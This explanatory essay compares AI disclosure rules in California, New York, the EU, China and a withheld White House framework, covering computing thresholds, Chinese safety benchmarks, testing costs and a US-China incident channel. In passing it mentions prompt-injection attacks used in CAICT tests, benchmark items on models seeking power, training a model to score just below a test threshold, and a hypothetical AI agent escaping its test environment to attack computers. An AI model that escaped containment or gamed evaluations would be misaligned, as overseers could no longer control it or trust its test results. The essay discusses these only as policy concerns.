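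The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
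|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold for the main safety duties | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Published | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results | Much the same as in California | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and safety results where needed to assess or reduce risk |
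| Sent to officials | Risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and safety report; serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU asks companies for more information than California does, but most of it goes to officials. The AI Act doesn't require companies to publish their dangerous-capability evaluation results. Under the EU's code of practice, companies' public summaries may omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their protections. Critics of one-sided disclosure might accept a similar compromise, in which a regulator sees the full results and competitors see little.

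For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, an EU fine of 3% would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Such a company could easily afford to break California's law if it valued secrecy enough, though it would also face a public lawsuit from the state's attorney general.

### Whether the laws reach Chinese developers

SB 53 contains no exemption for foreign companies or open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits a release of open weights. A Chinese company that trained a large enough model and offered it to Californians could therefore have the same duties as Anthropic. To collect a fine, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction and then find assets to claim.

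Many Chinese models may be too small to meet the laws' computing thresholds. DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3. At a realistic 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Reaching the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ on the same chips would take over 80 million GPU-hours.

Distillation widens this gap. SB 53 counts the computing power that went into a model and any earlier model it builds on, but doesn't mention the power used to train a separate teacher model. A company that trains on Claude's outputs can gain some of the benefit of Anthropic's computing without counting it towards the threshold. The state could address this, since California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

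California's rules for large companies depend on revenue as well as computing power. Alibaba easily exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, but a start-up may not. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 without dangerous-capability results would have broken the law if K3 was over the computing threshold, Moonshot and its affiliates had enough revenue in 2025, and California had jurisdiction. If their revenue was lower, the law would have required only the basic facts. So few Chinese models have published results that few Chinese developers can be following the rules for large companies, whether or not those rules bind them.

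The EU has a clearer claim over foreign developers, who normally have to appoint a representative there. It exempts models that meet its definition of open from that duty and from some paperwork, but not from publishing a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. V3, which DeepSeek released before the rules applied, would fall below the computing threshold for systemic risk, although the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't count as open anyway, because large companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

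No Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories in August 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way. DeepSeek's December policy uses much of the EU's vocabulary, which may be an early sign that the company is preparing to show that it complies.

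### Chinese rules and tests

China regulates AI services more closely than the United States does, but doesn't require the kind of publication that SB 53 does. Companies must register generative AI services that are open to the public. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* describes an analysis by Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium, who found 3,739 generative AI tools in the official registry. Foreigners can learn from the registry which products exist, but not how dangerous the underlying models are. The United States has no comparable list.

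China's general guidance on AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The 2025 version already discussed loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. But no Chinese rule imposes special duties on a model for exceeding a certain amount of computing power or showing a dangerous ability. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that China's approach to frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming (testing in which experts try to make a model misbehave). Zhang said it relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

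CAICT, the state research institute, publishes the closest thing to public test results from an official body. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. CAICT then published new results every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024 it tested seven language models and nine that also handle images, using attacks such as prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to try to take over a model. CAICT did not publicly attribute the scores to particular companies.

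In July 2025 CAICT released an assessment of 15 models that write code, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, found these results intriguing but noted that CAICT had anonymised most of what it reported. CAICT also wrote that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model had produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. That means the rate tripled, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Because the model is unnamed, customers can't avoid it and foreign developers can't tell which rival has the problem.

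Anonymous results still have some use. Officials and other developers can learn from them that a type of failure is common, and companies may be more willing to take part if a bad score won't embarrass them. CAICT runs the tests with an industry alliance whose members make many of the models. Its 2026 assessments fall into five categories and cover areas such as the safety of AI coding, smartphones and agents. CAICT's certificates may become the main thing customers see, as DeMarzo and colleagues' work on seller-chosen tests would predict.

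Other Chinese projects have become less active. When Ding checked in mid-2025, the SuperCLUE group had not added models to its safety benchmark since January 2024, and Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had not updated their benchmark, Flames, since December 2023.

### The White House framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. It rules out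 using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but then decided not to release it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Another Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), reported in September that officials had shown the framework to companies at a meeting on 4 August but had not let them scan or photograph it. It also found that the framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly.

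Most of what outsiders know about the White House framework comes from people who were briefed on it. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During a review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework excludes open models, so it would not cover a Chinese release such as Kimi K3 even if Moonshot volunteered. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and liability for American companies that host them.

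Participation may not be entirely voluntary in practice. In June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models returned, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). That precedent gives companies a strong reason to cooperate with a review.

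The government may also have limited what its own testers publish. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings about frontier models. Budd saw publication as a way to compete with China. He asked officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible, partly because its public evaluations had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones and had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

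CAISI did publish its joint assessment of Kimi K3 the following month, so any ban evidently did not cover every Chinese model. If it held for American ones, the public would get government results about Chinese models but depend on American companies' own system cards, which would then matter more. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) later reported that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence.

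### Reasons for the secrecy, and objections

The White House has said little about why it withheld the framework. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports its argument that parts of the process had to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. That explains the secrecy of the benchmarks and the threshold, which the order classifies, but the order doesn't classify the framework. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the administration wasn't going to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, which explains little about why it withheld the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not respond when asked for a reason.

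These stated reasons did not include concern about foreign rivals, though it was part of the background. The order's aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and in September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of keeping AI out of adversaries' hands, CyberScoop reported. Neither statement was about the decision to withhold the framework, so anyone who cites that decision as official support for the case against one-sided disclosure is guessing at the motive.

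Rivalry with China would also justify only part of the secrecy. China could learn from a published cyber threshold which abilities most alarm American officials, and a developer that knew the exact tests might train its model to score just below the threshold. But a Chinese laboratory would gain little from rules on who may enter a secure room or how a company should report an accident.

People on both the left and right criticised the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who works on competition with China, called it "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Twenty-eight groups, from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that officials might need to withhold some passages, but wanted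 the standards and procedures published. They argued that secrecy favoured the largest companies over smaller and open-source developers, and left Congress without information it needed to write laws.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on 1 September for the framework and related records. It feared that officials could favour some companies and punish others without outsiders noticing (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents.

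### What testing and publishing cost

Disclosure can also weaken a leader by using up money and time. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of testing. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, at about $5 million and $15 million, and assumed that similar work would cost a large company $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% at the lower figure and 0.03% at the higher one.

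People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested an estimate of 1% of training costs instead. He allowed another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits. He estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, so a 2% cost would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. Letting China buy advanced American chips could reduce it to around two times.

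Expressing delay as a percentage of training costs understates its importance, though. A one-month testing delay is a seventh of the average American lead that Epoch AI calculated. The developer doesn't lose the whole month, because its engineers can use the model internally during the tests, but its customers have to wait for the release.

Publishing causes very little of this delay. A company that would run the tests anyway needs extra time only to write up the results and have lawyers check them. The White House framework, by contrast, could add up to 30 days before even trusted partners get a model. It gives the public no results, and withholding them doesn't make the review faster.

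The burden could be heavier for small companies. *AI Model Facts* (Perault), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that start-ups lack the lawyers and policy staff to make sure that every required statement is correct. It proposes requiring only a short fact sheet with items such as the release date, supported languages and scores on standard benchmarks. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in light rules. SB 53 already partly addresses this concern by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from publishing safety results.

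Perault also objects on constitutional grounds. Federal appeals judges have ruled against parts of two Californian laws that made internet companies assess risks to children or explain how they moderate content, because those requirements compelled speech. He thinks the same reasoning would defeat laws that require developers to speculate about future dangers. SB 53 requires companies to summarise assessments they have done under their own frameworks, and that requirement may be easier to defend. If a court struck it down, American developers would again be free to publish nothing, at least in California.

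### Disclosure between governments

State laws can't force Beijing to make Chinese companies publish more. The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China stressed in its account that AI should stay under human control. Neither account included a promise to publish test results.

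An incident channel is a sensible place to start, because it avoids much of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. If an American agent escapes its test environment and attacks Chinese computers, Beijing needs to know quickly what is happening and that the attack was unintended, but it doesn't need the model's benchmark scores. Each side can share such a warning without showing how close the race is. But the channel depends on each government learning about incidents from its own companies and being willing to admit them to a rival. The White House framework's lack of a public reporting process matters less here, since a private report to officials would be enough.

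On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. China belongs to the G20 but not to the G7, so the Compact offers a better chance than the G7's reporting scheme of getting both US and Chinese developers to disclose.

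If governments accepted as disclosure a general statement that a company manages its risks, Chinese developers could sign as easily as they signed earlier commitments, and publish as little afterwards. For a stronger standard, governments could borrow from California and the EU and require a short public summary of results for each major model, a fuller report to a trusted evaluator, and a note of what the developer left out. The hardest part would be choosing an evaluator that the US and Chinese governments both trusted with results from their countries' best models.
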